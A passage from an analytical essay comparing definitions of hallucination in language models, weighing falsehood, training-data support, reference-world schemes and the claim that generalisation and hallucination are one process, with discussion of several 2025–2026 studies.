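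Other researchers divide errors differently. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) is close to HalluLens in separating persistent falsehoods, which come from myths or from outdated or flawed data, from random but plausible inventions. It tells them apart by whether the model makes the error consistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, ask whether the model can be brought to give the right answer without new information. They define a hallucination as a confidently wrong answer, then reword the question and vary the instructions and settings. They call the error a "semantic illusion" if any variation produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty.

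Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which were hard to correct even with external knowledge. This is evidence that the choice of remedy should depend on whether the model can still reach the right answer, which is a separate question from whether the training data support the wrong one. If a model repeats a myth however the question is worded, or confidently gets a stranger's birthday wrong every time, the error would be a confabulation in either case. Bang and colleagues would call only the birthday error a hallucination.

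The argument from remedies therefore supports recording the causes of errors separately, but it does not show that only some errors should be called hallucinations. Doctors treat bacterial and viral pneumonia differently and still call both pneumonia. Ravichander and colleagues likewise expect developers to need several complementary remedies, yet they call all three of their error types hallucinations. The narrower use of the word also has a practical disadvantage, because someone who reads that a model rarely hallucinates will probably assume that its answers are mostly true, which a low hallucination rate under the HalluLens definition does not guarantee.

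### Claims that the training data do not justify

Another definition calls a hallucination an assertion by an AI that is "unjustified by its training data". Justification requires more than a supporting passage, so this definition differs from the strong reading, although the two sound alike. A juror who hears one unreliable witness accuse the defendant and ten reliable ones provide an alibi has some evidence of guilt, but is not justified in believing the defendant guilty. Similarly, training data that contain both news reports and conspiracy websites about Obama's birth justify the claim that he was born in Hawaii, not Kenya. A placeholder package name in a programming tutorial does not justify the claim that the package exists.

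This normative version solves the main problem with the any-part rule while still distinguishing hallucination from falsehood. Biologists believed that human cells had 48 chromosomes until researchers counted 46 in the 1950s. If a model trained only on earlier textbooks answered "48", the answer would be false, but its training data would justify it. The answer would be a hallucination under the falsehood definition, but only a mistake inherited from good sources under the normative version.

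An evaluator has to decide which sources deserve trust and how much evidence is enough. Bang and colleagues chose the training data as their standard largely to avoid depending on an outside authority, but judging reliability partly reintroduces one. The data can help, since they include corrections, reviews and articles that debunk other articles, but the evaluator still needs standards for weighing them. Those standards also affect how strongly a model may state a claim. If good historians disagree about the cause of a war, the training data may not justify stating either explanation as fact, but they do justify saying that historians disagree.

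## The view that hallucination is falsehood against a stated reference

The falsehood definition is closest to everyday usage. Merriam-Webster defines the computing sense of *hallucination* as "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm, and OpenAI's researchers define the term in almost the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine wants the right dose and has probably never seen the training data. That person cares whether a text in the data states the dose only because it makes the answer more likely to be right.

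The definition also doesn't count new output as hallucination if the output is true. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested models on chess positions they created by playing 14 random legal moves from a real puzzle position. They asked, for example, whether one piece could capture another or whether a certain move would give check. Almost certainly nobody had written about these positions before. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reason before answering, it got only 0.3% of about 350 questions wrong. The strict definition would count all its correct answers as hallucinations, whereas the falsehood definition counts only the errors.

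### What the definition covers

The word "misleading" in Merriam-Webster's definition covers some true answers, such as the statement that no trial has found a drug harmful when nobody has run a trial. OpenAI's definition leaves these out. Read literally, both definitions would count the false sentences in a short story that a user requested as hallucinations. Dictionary.com's entry for *hallucination* avoids this by requiring the false information to be "contrary to the intent of the user" and presented as fact.

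"Plausible" rules out fewer answers than it seems to. OpenAI's paper gives the example of asking models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but some models answered six or seven, which nobody who looked at the word would believe. The paper treats these answers as hallucinations, so "plausible" must mean something like "fluent and of the right kind" rather than "believable".

Whether a claim is true can also depend on what the user meant. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The paper acknowledges that its definition cannot handle this case, because the definition depends only on the prompt and the response.

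Merriam-Webster defines hallucination, in the older, medical sense, as a perception without an external stimulus. Such a perception does not have to be false. If a drug makes someone hear a phone ring, that person is hallucinating even if a phone is ringing out of earshot. The medical sense is therefore closer to the support definition, under which a lucky guess is a hallucination.

The main practical problem with the falsehood definition is that an evaluator has to know the truth. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that a verifiable answer is often unavailable for rare and specialised concepts, which models are most likely to make things up about. The researchers instead ask about invented concepts, which they can be sure do not exist. Models behaved much the same way with invented concepts as with rare ones.

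### How falsehood relates to lack of grounding

OpenAI's paper proves a lower bound on how often a pretrained model makes errors. It then remarks that many people define hallucination as output "not grounded in the training data" or the prompt, and that the bound applies to their definition too. This is because the proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. A false claim cannot be grounded in data that are entirely true, so every false claim is also ungrounded. If F is the set of false claims and U the set of ungrounded ones, then F is contained in U, and

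P(F) ≤ P(U),

where P is the probability that a claim the model makes belongs to the set. If at least 20% of the model's claims are false, at least 20% are ungrounded.

The argument requires that any claim grounded in true data also be true, which depends on the inferences allowed. Suppose the training data accurately describe a thousand species of bird that fly and never mention the kiwi. The conclusion that kiwis fly has good inductive support but is false. If the definition of support accepts such inferences, a false claim can be grounded in true data. The data must also still be true when the user asks. Every text that called Keir Starmer prime minister may have been correct when it was written, but by August 2026 the claim was false, even though it was still grounded in those texts.

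Even if the training data are perfect, an ungrounded claim can be true, such as a lucky guess that a stranger's birthday is 3 March. A model that produced only correct sums absent from its training data would have a hallucination rate of zero under the falsehood definition and 100% under the strict one. A proof that a model rarely produces false claims would therefore not show that it rarely produces ungrounded ones.

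When the training data contain errors, neither the set of false claims nor the set of ungrounded claims contains the other. A myth repeated from a website is false but grounded, while a birthday guessed correctly is true but ungrounded. OpenAI's paper predicts that errors in the data will make a model's error rate even higher than the bound. This prediction is reasonable for false claims but does not extend to ungrounded ones. If 12% of a model's claims are false and 5% of its claims are falsehoods repeated from the data, it follows only that at least 7% of its claims are ungrounded.

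The falsehood definition counts myths repeated from training data as hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of OpenAI's paper, states that falsehoods in training data can cause hallucinations. Under Bang and colleagues' any-part rule, these myths are not hallucinations, so the two groups could report different hallucination rates even if they agreed on every fact about a model's output and its training data.

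Another formal version of the falsehood definition also assumes that the training data is true. *Hallucination is Inevitable: An Innate Limitation of Large Language Models*, as described in Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), defines the truth as a function f that gives the only correct output for each input. All training examples come from f. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples it has been trained on, its output differs from f's for at least one input. Since only one output is correct, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer. OpenAI's paper counts "I don't know" as a valid response, which is closer to ordinary usage, since someone who admits ignorance has said nothing false about the subject.

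### A definition with an adjustable reference

"False" can mean false according to a document, a database or the real world. Liu and colleagues make this choice an explicit part of their definition, which has four components:

- The reference world W determines what is true. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories (such as instructions and earlier conversation) and rules about which combinations of these are allowed.
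- The view function V selects the part of W that is relevant to an input x. In their examples, it is the part that the model can see.
- The conflict policy P determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function T uses W and P to label each claim c as true, false or unknown.

If C(y) is the set of claims in an output y, then y hallucinates with respect to W and P exactly when

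T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

In one of their examples, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami and adds that his novels explore alienation. W contains the real-world facts, including the official Nobel records. V is empty because the model has no documents to consult. Jon Fosse won the prize, so the output is a hallucination even though the claim about Murakami's novels is true.

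Longer answers are more likely to count as hallucinations because one false claim is enough. If each claim in a biography has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a biography with 50 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood. OpenAI's paper uses the same all-or-nothing rule for simplicity but suggests that considering degrees of hallucination would be natural in such cases.

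Because W includes rules, it can determine the truth of far more claims than anyone has recorded. In chess, W includes the position and the rules of the game. If a pawn blocks White's only line of attack on Black's queen, the claim that White can capture the queen in one move is false, even if the position has never occurred before.

### Holmes and Freedonia

In the Sherlock Holmes example, the reply that he is fictional and has no real address contains two claims. Suppose W is the passage that gives his address, and nothing may override it. Then the claim about the address is false, but the claim that he is fictional is unknown, because the passage contains nothing about whether he is. If W is the real world, both claims are true. The answer "221B Baker Street" is true according to the passage but false as a statement about where a real person lives.

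Whether the model's answer in the Freedonia example counts as a hallucination depends on the conflict policy. Before asking for the capital, the user says that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York, which conflicts with the document describing it as a fictional country from a film. Liu and colleagues choose a policy under which retrieved documents override everything else, including the user's question, so the model's answer, "Freedstadt", is false. If the user's statement overrode the document, Freedonia would count as a real country whose capital no source names. The answer would then be unknown rather than false, so it would not count as a hallucination.

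Their "unknown" label for the claim that Freedonia has two million people is less convincing. They chose it because nobody knows the population of Freedonia in its fictional world, but they judged the same answer's claim about the capital by the real world. A nonexistent country has no real population either, so by that standard both claims should be labeled false. If they judged both by the film, both would be unknown, since Freedonia may have a fictional capital. Stating W and P in advance does not remove the need to interpret each claim.

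### Deriving the other definitions

Different settings of this scheme give several rival definitions. If W is the real world, the scheme gives the falsehood definition. If W is the training data, the definition depends on how the truth function treats claims that the data neither confirm nor contradict.

If claims that the training data neither establish nor contradict are left unknown, we get the weak reading of "consistent with the training data", under which the invented description of the Storyhouse bookstore is not a hallucination. The closed-world assumption treats unknown claims as false, which makes the description a hallucination. Under this assumption, we get the strict definition if only claims stated in the data count as true. We get the support definition if claims that follow from the data by an accepted inference also count.

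The table shows how each setting would classify three outputs. It assumes that the data contain neither the person's birthday nor the sum, and that they repeat the myth without correcting it.

| Definition | Reference | Claims the reference does not settle | Correct guess at a birthday | New, correct sum | Myth from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The real world | Unknown | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
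| Weak reading of "consistent" | Training data | Unknown | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Strict | Claims stated in the training data | False | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Support | Training data and what follows from them | False | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |

Liu and colleagues make a closed-world assumption in one of their examples, without using the term. A model summarises an article about a company called TechCorp, and their rules describe the article as "complete and authoritative". Completeness makes no difference to the summary's errors, because they contradict the article. For instance, the summary says that TechCorp exceeded analysts' expectations when the article says it missed them. But completeness would matter for the summary of an article about London's mayoral election that correctly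 added "2016". If the article is complete, "2016" can count as false; otherwise it is unknown and not a hallucination, although Maynez and colleagues classed it as one.

The derivation of the strict and support definitions fails for negative claims. If a railway timetable lists no train at 9:15, the closed-world assumption makes "there is no train at 9:15" true, but under the strict definition that claim is a hallucination unless the timetable states it. The support definition has a similar problem with Storyhouse. An incomplete set of web pages implies neither that Storyhouse exists nor that it doesn't, so both claims lack support.

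To reproduce these definitions exactly, the truth function would have to label both a claim and its denial false. The formal scheme allows this, but the function would no longer describe a world, because in any ordinary world one of the two is true. It would be simpler to count an output as a hallucination if any of its claims is not true according to the reference, which would include unknown claims, but this would change the definition itself rather than one of its settings.

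### Confident answers to unanswerable questions

The later HalluWorld tests illustrate why it is difficult to exempt unknown claims. HalluWorld still defines hallucination as a claim that is false in the reference world. In one set of tests, that world is the full state of a Linux computer, but the model is given only a record of commands and their output. When the record does not contain the answer to a question, the correct response is "cannot determine", and any definite answer counts as a hallucination. GPT-5.5 answered 23.1% of these questions incorrectly, compared with less than 3% in every other category.

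Suppose a model is asked whether a certain file exists and answers "yes", although the record does not show the file. If the file does exist, the answer is true in the reference world, so it is not a hallucination under the formal definition. The scoring would still count it as one, which seems right because the model had no basis for its answer.

One way to reconcile the two is to read the answer as falsely claiming that the record shows the file exists. But if a confident answer always includes a claim to have evidence, a model that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday has also said something false. The falsehood definition would then count lucky guesses as hallucinations, as the support definition does, but it would have to judge claims that the model never explicitly made.

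Under the annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a description is a hallucination if it is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be" given the picture. But an annotator should accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. This is the support definition with a picture as the reference, and it doesn't require assuming that whatever the picture omits is false.

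### Whether the scheme unifies the definitions

Liu and colleagues want researchers to state which reference they use, but do not try to identify one correct reference. Without that information, a report that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little. A model may become more faithful to the documents it summarises while becoming less accurate about the world. Under their scheme, these results do not conflict, because the two tests use different reference worlds.

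This is a benefit, but it mostly moves the dispute to the choice of W. Bang and colleagues use the training data, Ravichander and colleagues use established knowledge, and the scheme gives neither group a reason to change its mind. Kalai and colleagues avoid the question by proving their results for an abstract set of errors, which lets them "side-step these definitional tangles".

Liu and colleagues respond to three alternative views, one of which is that a common definition is unnecessary because tasks such as summarisation and web browsing need different engineering solutions. They reply that a common scheme can explain why a solution works for one task and not another. Searching for documents helps a lot with factual questions, whose answers are in documents, but barely helps an agent navigate a website, where the truth depends on how the site behaves. This reply is persuasive, but it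 supports using the scheme to compare tests more than adopting any particular definition.

Liu and colleagues agree that better access to information helps with hallucination, because the model can see more, but they don't think it is a complete solution, since a model can still misread a document and some answers have to be inferred. They give the example of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. A search might find the relevant physics and biology but not the answer, so a reference limited to recorded answers could not settle the question.

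The remaining view is that hallucination is mainly a problem of confidence, with models answering when they should admit uncertainty. Liu and colleagues imagine a web-browsing agent that does not know a page has a "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, so that its confidence matches its chance of being right, it may say that it is unsure how to continue, and so avoid hallucinating but still fail at the task. The example shows that calibration is not enough for success, but it does not refute the confidence view, since by their account the agent avoids hallucinating by admitting its uncertainty.

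Their explanation of the definition also conflicts with the definition. They describe hallucinations as errors that come from incorrect beliefs about the reference world, as distinct from cases where a model knows it is uncertain but has been trained to sound confident. The formal definition does not mention beliefs. If a model bluffs and its answer is false, the output is a hallucination, whatever the model believed. Elsewhere they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. The formal version is better for evaluators, who can check a claim against a reference without establishing what the model believes. It also counts false bluffs as hallucinations, which matters because OpenAI's paper attributes many hallucinations to tests that reward models for guessing.

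## The view that generalisation and hallucination are one process

Under the strict, support and falsehood definitions, a model hallucinates only some of the time. On the fourth view, a model does the same thing every time, and only a later check separates generalisation from hallucination. In the earlier example, the model would have guessed "Burnham" in the same way even if he had never become prime minister.

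### The origin of the slogan

The best-known version of this view comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a post on X on 9 December 2023, part of which appears in Neowin's *Bug or a feature?*, he wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and called large language models (LLMs) "dream machines". In his account, a prompt starts a dream guided by the model's hazy memory of its training documents, and the result is usually useful. People complain of hallucination only when the dream contains factual errors, although the model is doing "what it always does". Karpathy contrasted this with a search engine, which only returns stored documents. A search engine cannot hallucinate under the strict definition, but it also cannot answer a question that no document answers.

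A later repost, titled *Fake news*, presents the text as a reminder that hallucinations are "inevitable". Karpathy's position was milder. He qualified his claim with "in some sense". According to The Decoder, he also accepted that hallucinations can be a problem in AI assistants and saw ways to make assistants more reliable.

### How a model fills in what training leaves blank

Karpathy offered an image rather than an argument. Wong (2025), in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, tried to supply the argument. Consider only sentences of three words, and imagine a table with a row for every possible pair of opening words and a column for every possible third word. Each cell records how often that third word follows that opening in the training data. (Wong gives each word position its own dimension, which makes the table a tensor, the general name for a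 table with any number of dimensions.)

Training constrains only the rows whose opening occurs in the data. If "mouse eats" always continues with "cheese", the model learns to give "cheese" a high probability in that row and every other word a low one. If "mouse eat" never occurs, training doesn't penalise any prediction in its row. But a language model gives every possible next word a probability after any opening, so it fills in those rows too. Wong calls a triple an "artifact" if it is absent from the training data but the model gives it a high probability.

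How a model fills the blank rows depends partly on the rank of the tables it can represent. The rank of a table is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it. A model with small weight matrices can produce only tables of low rank, and repeating a pattern in the blank rows often lowers the rank. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), an earlier paper by Wong, gives the example of five facts, "a f v", "b g v", "c h v", "d i v" and "e j v". A table with only these facts has rank 5. A model that always outputs "v" gets all five right with a table of rank 1. However, the five first words and five second words make 25 possible openings, so this model also produces 20 triples that were not in its training data.

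Wong looked for artifacts in toy models, counting only new triples in which the model gave the third word a probability of at least 0.95. A single-layer model, trained separately on 400 random datasets, produced between 5 and 20 times as many artifacts as there were training triples. Wong then trained 165 models of different sizes on a single set of 29 triples. The smaller models produced more artifacts, as one would expect if low rank encourages them. But even the larger models produced more than ten times as many artifacts as training triples, so a shortage of parameters cannot fully explain them.

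Blank rows greatly outnumber trained ones, which makes these ratios less surprising. The set of 29 triples used 44 different words, which left 1,907 openings that the models had never seen. Ten artifacts per training triple would fill about 15% of them. The 400 datasets were also random, so they contained no rule from which a model could work out a correct new triple. The experiment shows that small models fill blanks confidently, but not that models reach correct answers to new cases in the same way.

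### Mice and siblings

Wong relies on two invented examples for that part of the argument. In one, a model learns "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese". In the other, a model learns "Jack Jill siblings" and "Jane John siblings", where each triple means that the two people named are siblings.

| Cheese example | Siblings example | Where the triple comes from |
|---|---|---|
| mouse eats cheese | Jack Jill siblings | Training data |
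| mice eat cheese | Jane John siblings | Training data |
| mouse eat cheese | Jack John siblings | The model fills it in |
| mice eats cheese | Jane Jill siblings | The model fills it in |

The two datasets have the same mathematical structure. A user who typed "mice eats" would probably be happy with "cheese", despite the bad grammar. But "siblings" is a hallucination if Jack and John are father and son, or unrelated. Wong concludes that the label is "subjective" and that a model cannot distinguish artifacts that meet an external standard from those that don't.

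This is right for a model that has seen only two triples. For such a model, "mouse" and "Jack" are interchangeable symbols, and so are "cheese" and "siblings". But someone who knows English can tell the two sentences apart without consulting any family records. "Mice eats cheese" rewords a claim already in the training data, so even the strict definition would not count it as a hallucination, whereas "Jack and John are siblings" is a new claim that nothing in the data supports.

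A model trained on ordinary text may also have evidence that separates the two cases. Wong accepts that a sentence such as "Jack John friends" could prevent the artifact, but points out that no dataset contains such a sentence for every pair of people. The dataset may not need one for every pair, because a model could learn from many descriptions of families that two people who each have a sibling are usually not siblings of each other. Leaving the blank empty would then be a generalisation too. OpenAI's paper is more cautious than Wong, saying that pretrained models will hallucinate if they cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts.

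### Five models and a hundred invented people

Better evidence comes from full-sized language models. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts it learned in training that are not in the prompt. They fine-tuned five models, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, on statements about 100 invented people.

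In one version of the experiment, Huang and colleagues divided the people into five groups of 20 and assigned each group a city. The training data stated where everyone lived but gave the language of only four people in each group, such as French for the group in Paris. They then tested whether the model would predict the same language for the other 16.

Four other versions used arbitrary pairings. One gave each city the wrong language, such as Mandarin for Paris. The others paired a country of birth with a programming language, a profession with a disliked colour, and a sport with a taste in music. Huang and colleagues count the expected answer as generalisation in the city–language version and as hallucination in the other four. They would count it as hallucination, for example, if a model learned that some people who live in Paris code in Java and concluded that Raul, who also lives in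 Paris, does too.

Each model ranked ten possible answers by probability. Five were facts, such as cities, and five were implications, such as languages. The table gives the average position of the expected answer over three runs, where 0 is the top. Ranking at random would give 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer was a language would score 2.

| Model | City–language | City–wrong language | Country–programming language | Profession–colour | Sport–music |
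|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models nearly always put the right language first. They also learned many of the arbitrary pairings, and 17 of those 20 scores are better than 2. Qwen failed on wrong languages and programming languages, and Mistral did no better than chance on wrong languages. The scores are best cases, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best test result. The scores show that models can learn such associations from four examples, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

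The effect also appeared with real names. Huang and colleagues took 500 people from a question-answering dataset, randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports, and gave the sport for half of the people. The average positions ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen. A model that ranked the ten sports in random order would average 4.5. Llama's average of 2.29 is uninformative because its standard error was 4.26.

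The models had probably learned in pretraining that people in Paris speak French, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this made the real pairing easier to learn than the arbitrary one. A model could therefore have given the right language without using the four examples. If so, its correct answers came from pretraining and its "hallucinations" from a new association, so the scores don't show that one process produced both.

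It is also debatable whether the arbitrary answers are hallucinations. Raul does not exist, so "Raul codes in Java" is not false in the way a wrong birthday is. In the training data, everyone in Raul's group whose programming language is known uses the same one, which is some evidence that Raul does too. Huang and colleagues call the answer a hallucination because living in a city does not cause anyone to use a particular programming language. But a connection can be reliable without being causal, as when a falling barometer predicts a storm. The researchers base this label on their own knowledge of cities and programmers, which supports the idea that people apply it from outside the model.

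### Why training favours these associations

Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a much smaller model, a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its value matrix determines what the model takes from each word, and its output matrix turns that into scores for the possible answers. Theorists often simplify such models by replacing the two matrices with their product and training that directly. This changes what the model learns, though not what it can represent. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 20 fact–implication pairs. For each pair, the training data included both the fact and the implication for one person, but only the fact for three others. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices predicted the missing implications.

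Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, favours some settings over others. Huang and colleagues prove that it steers the merged version towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and the version with separate matrices towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns in the matrix. The norm therefore tends to be small when a few shared patterns account for the whole matrix.

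A simplified example with two people shows the difference. Suppose the data state that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, but state only that Raul lives in Paris. Write 1 for each known association and x for the blank:

| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x is 0, so minimising it leaves the blank empty. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1. Raul's row then matches Alice's, and a single pattern accounts for the table. The calculation would be the same if the second column were "speaks French".

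The theorem also gives a minimum strength for the new association. Define the margin as the amount by which the expected answer outscores any other answer, and scale the weights so that the margin is at least 1 on every training example. For a person whose implication is missing, the margin is then at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1),

where m_train is the number of people per group shown with both the fact and the implication, and m_test is the number shown with only the fact. With 4 and 16 people, as in the main experiment, the margin is at least 0.5. It is above zero even if a single person is shown with both, and whether the association is causal makes no difference.

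This result may also explain why Wong's larger toy models still produced so many artifacts. They may have had enough capacity for a table without artifacts, but gradient descent could still be biased towards one with shared patterns. The proof covers only a single layer with a simplified form of attention that gives the person and the relation fixed weights. The results from the five large models are consistent with it, but they don't prove that the same mathematics explains them.

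### False memorisation and false generalisation

Wong does not apply the argument to hallucinations in which a model fails to fit its training data, or fits the data so closely that it repeats their mistakes. Bowen Xu divides hallucinations into false memorisation, in which a model contradicts a fact in its training data, and false generalisation, in which it gives a wrong answer about a case the data do not cover. Xu classes errors caused by a change in the world, such as naming a country's former capital, as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination, so "Keir Starmer" would be neither type.

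Xu argues that developers can in principle correct false memorisation, because the model has only finitely many known cases to fit. The argument assumes that the model has enough memory, which Guo and Li's results make doubtful for large numbers of arbitrary facts.

Xu argues that false generalisation is inevitable in an open world, where a system faces an unlimited range of situations and the future may not resemble the past. Xu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which concludes from its regular meals that it will always be fed, but the farmer then slaughters it. Xu also cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than another across all possible problems. A method can do better only if it suits the regularities of the problems it meets. Nothing during training therefore determines whether a particular answer to an unseen question will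 be a fact or a hallucination.

The argument establishes that experience cannot guarantee correct answers, but not that a model must give wrong ones, since it could decline to answer. Xu's example of 1*2 counts against declining every new question, but a model could decline to guess strangers' birthdays while still doing arithmetic. Xu's objection to training a second model to detect errors is more convincing. The detector would also have to generalise to new cases, so it could be wrong about them. The same is true of a model that learns when to decline.

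It is also unclear which of Xu's types covers a wrong answer about a stranger's birthday. Xu describes false generalisation as missing an answer that is absent from the training data but that a person could infer. Nobody could infer a birthday that appears nowhere in the data, and a model that gets it wrong has not misremembered it either. Xu's broader description, which covers any error about a case outside the data, would include this one. But "false generalisation" would then cover both a misapplied rule and a guess made without any rule.

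### Whether the processes look alike inside a model

Karpathy is right that a model predicts the next token in the same way whether its answer is true or false, but the internal steps that lead to the prediction may still differ. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model and a Mistral model 12,293 factual sentences to complete. When an answer was wrong, they blocked the model's access to the name of the person or thing the sentence was about and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they called the error an "associated" hallucination, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since many texts connect him with Chicago. They called the other errors "unassociated". For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might give Portland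 as her birthplace.

Inside the Llama model, associated hallucinations looked much like correct recall. Cheang and colleagues tried five ways of telling them from correct answers, using the model's internal states, its confidence or the popularity of the subject. The methods scored 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations. This difference is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the errors, but they found the same pattern when they interfered with other parts of the model.

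About 84% of the Llama model's errors were unassociated, so signals other than the truth of the answer could help separate most errors in this test from correct answers. This counts against the idea that only an outside standard distinguishes the two, although people had to mark answers right or wrong before the researchers could train the detectors that read internal states. The study compared hallucination with the recall of known facts and did not examine correct answers to new cases, which the fourth view claims are the same as hallucination.

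Other researchers have found that different errors have different mechanisms. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucinations in reasoning to two processes. Early in training, memorised knowledge overrides what the prompt states. Later, the model often replaces a chain of steps with a shortcut. By contrast, *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues) traces errors caused by irrelevant text in the prompt to a structured but flawed kind of generalisation, which fits the fourth view well.

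Generalisation and hallucination can also be connected without being the same process. Gengze Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, come close to the slogan when they describe hallucination about random facts as "unwanted generalization", meaning that the model's confidence in real facts spreads to false claims. But when the data also contain rules, they divide what a model retains from training into three parts:

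I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z).

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. W is the trained model, S its training set, Θ the rules, B the arbitrary facts, Z the full set of facts in the modelled world, and K the selection of facts from Z that went into the training set. The three terms on the right measure rule learning, memory for arbitrary facts, and "excess memorization", the model's record of which facts were in the training set.

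A model uses rules to answer new questions correctly and memory of arbitrary facts to reject false claims about them. Rules and memory compete for limited capacity, as in Guo and Li's account. If the model recognises every arbitrary fact, each bit of capacity per fact moved from memory to rules doubles the minimum share of false claims it accepts.

Xu and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained on invented family-style relations. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. They set the threshold for accepting a claim low enough to include every true fact, even conclusions absent from the training data. At a given model size, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then 6,400 led to more false claims about arbitrary facts. Larger models accepted fewer false claims while still accepting all the true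 conclusions, which would be impossible if hallucinations and correct generalisations were the same outputs.

### A shared mechanism and a shared definition

Wong concedes that the slogan is "vacuously true" if "generalisation" and "hallucination" both mean predictions outside the training set. Every correct sum that isn't in the training set is then a hallucination, as it is under the strict definition, and every invented birthday is a generalisation, so we learn nothing from the slogan about how models work. Wong's more interesting claim is that one mechanism produces both generalisations and hallucinations, which could be true even if the words mean different things.

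Generalising means giving *correct* outputs for new cases, so under the falsehood definition no claim can be both a generalisation and a hallucination, however similar the processes behind them. A weather forecaster may likewise use the same computer model for a forecast that comes true and for one that does not. Conversely, even if Cheang and colleagues are right that associated and unassociated errors arise differently, "Chicago" and "Portland" are both wrong answers.

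Judging only by the result also leads to an odd classification of lucky guesses. If a model correctly guesses a stranger's birthday, the answer would presumably count as a generalisation under the fourth view, because it is new and true. Yet the model has learned nothing that applies to other people's birthdays. "Generalisation" normally implies that a rule or pattern led to the answer, so the term depends on the process as well as the outcome.

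The shared mechanism matters more when a developer tries to enforce a definition. Wong suggests two ways to reduce artifacts: penalising confident predictions outside the training data, or training the model to answer "unsupported" after a sample of openings that the data do not contain. Either would apply a closed-world assumption to the chosen sentences, and Wong warns that it could also suppress useful generalisations. Wong compares this with online shops, which recommend products by filling in the ratings that customers have not given. Some recommendations are baffling, but a shop that filled in no ratings could not recommend anything. A developer could preserve more of the useful generalisations by penalising "Jack John siblings" and leaving "mice eats cheese" alone, but would first need a standard, such as support or truth, for telling them apart.

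## Whether a definition that forbids new output is coherent

The strict definition does not contradict itself, but someone who calls it incoherent could also mean that it misclassifies ordinary answers or that a model trained to obey it would be useless. It does misclassify many good answers, and as a training goal it suits only a narrow range of tools.

### Whether it contradicts itself

The strict definition is not contradictory, because a claim either appears in the training data or does not, so the same claim can't be both a hallucination and not one. A model can also avoid hallucinating under this definition. OpenAI's paper describes one model that answers "I don't know" to everything and another that reproduces a randomly chosen training text. Neither hallucinates under the strict definition, even if the training texts contain errors, and neither makes errors if the texts are free of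 them.

"I don't know" seems to be a claim about the model's own knowledge, and the training data are unlikely to contain that claim, so under the strict definition it has to count as declining to make a claim. Repeating a sentence also doesn't always repeat its claim. Whoever wrote "It is raining in Leeds today" meant a particular day, but a model that gives the sentence as an answer this afternoon makes a claim about a different day. The repeating model therefore avoids hallucinating only if readers take its output as quotation.

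The definition seems contradictory to people who also believe that every hallucination is a fault and that a correct answer to a new question is not a fault. If a model ever answers a new question correctly, the definition and both beliefs cannot all be right, so a defender of the strict definition has to give up one of the beliefs. Maynez and colleagues gave up the first belief for summaries when they accepted hallucinations that were factual and improved the text. "Hallucinated" then means something like "unsourced", and calling an output hallucinated does not by itself imply a fault.

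### How the verdict depends on the unit compared

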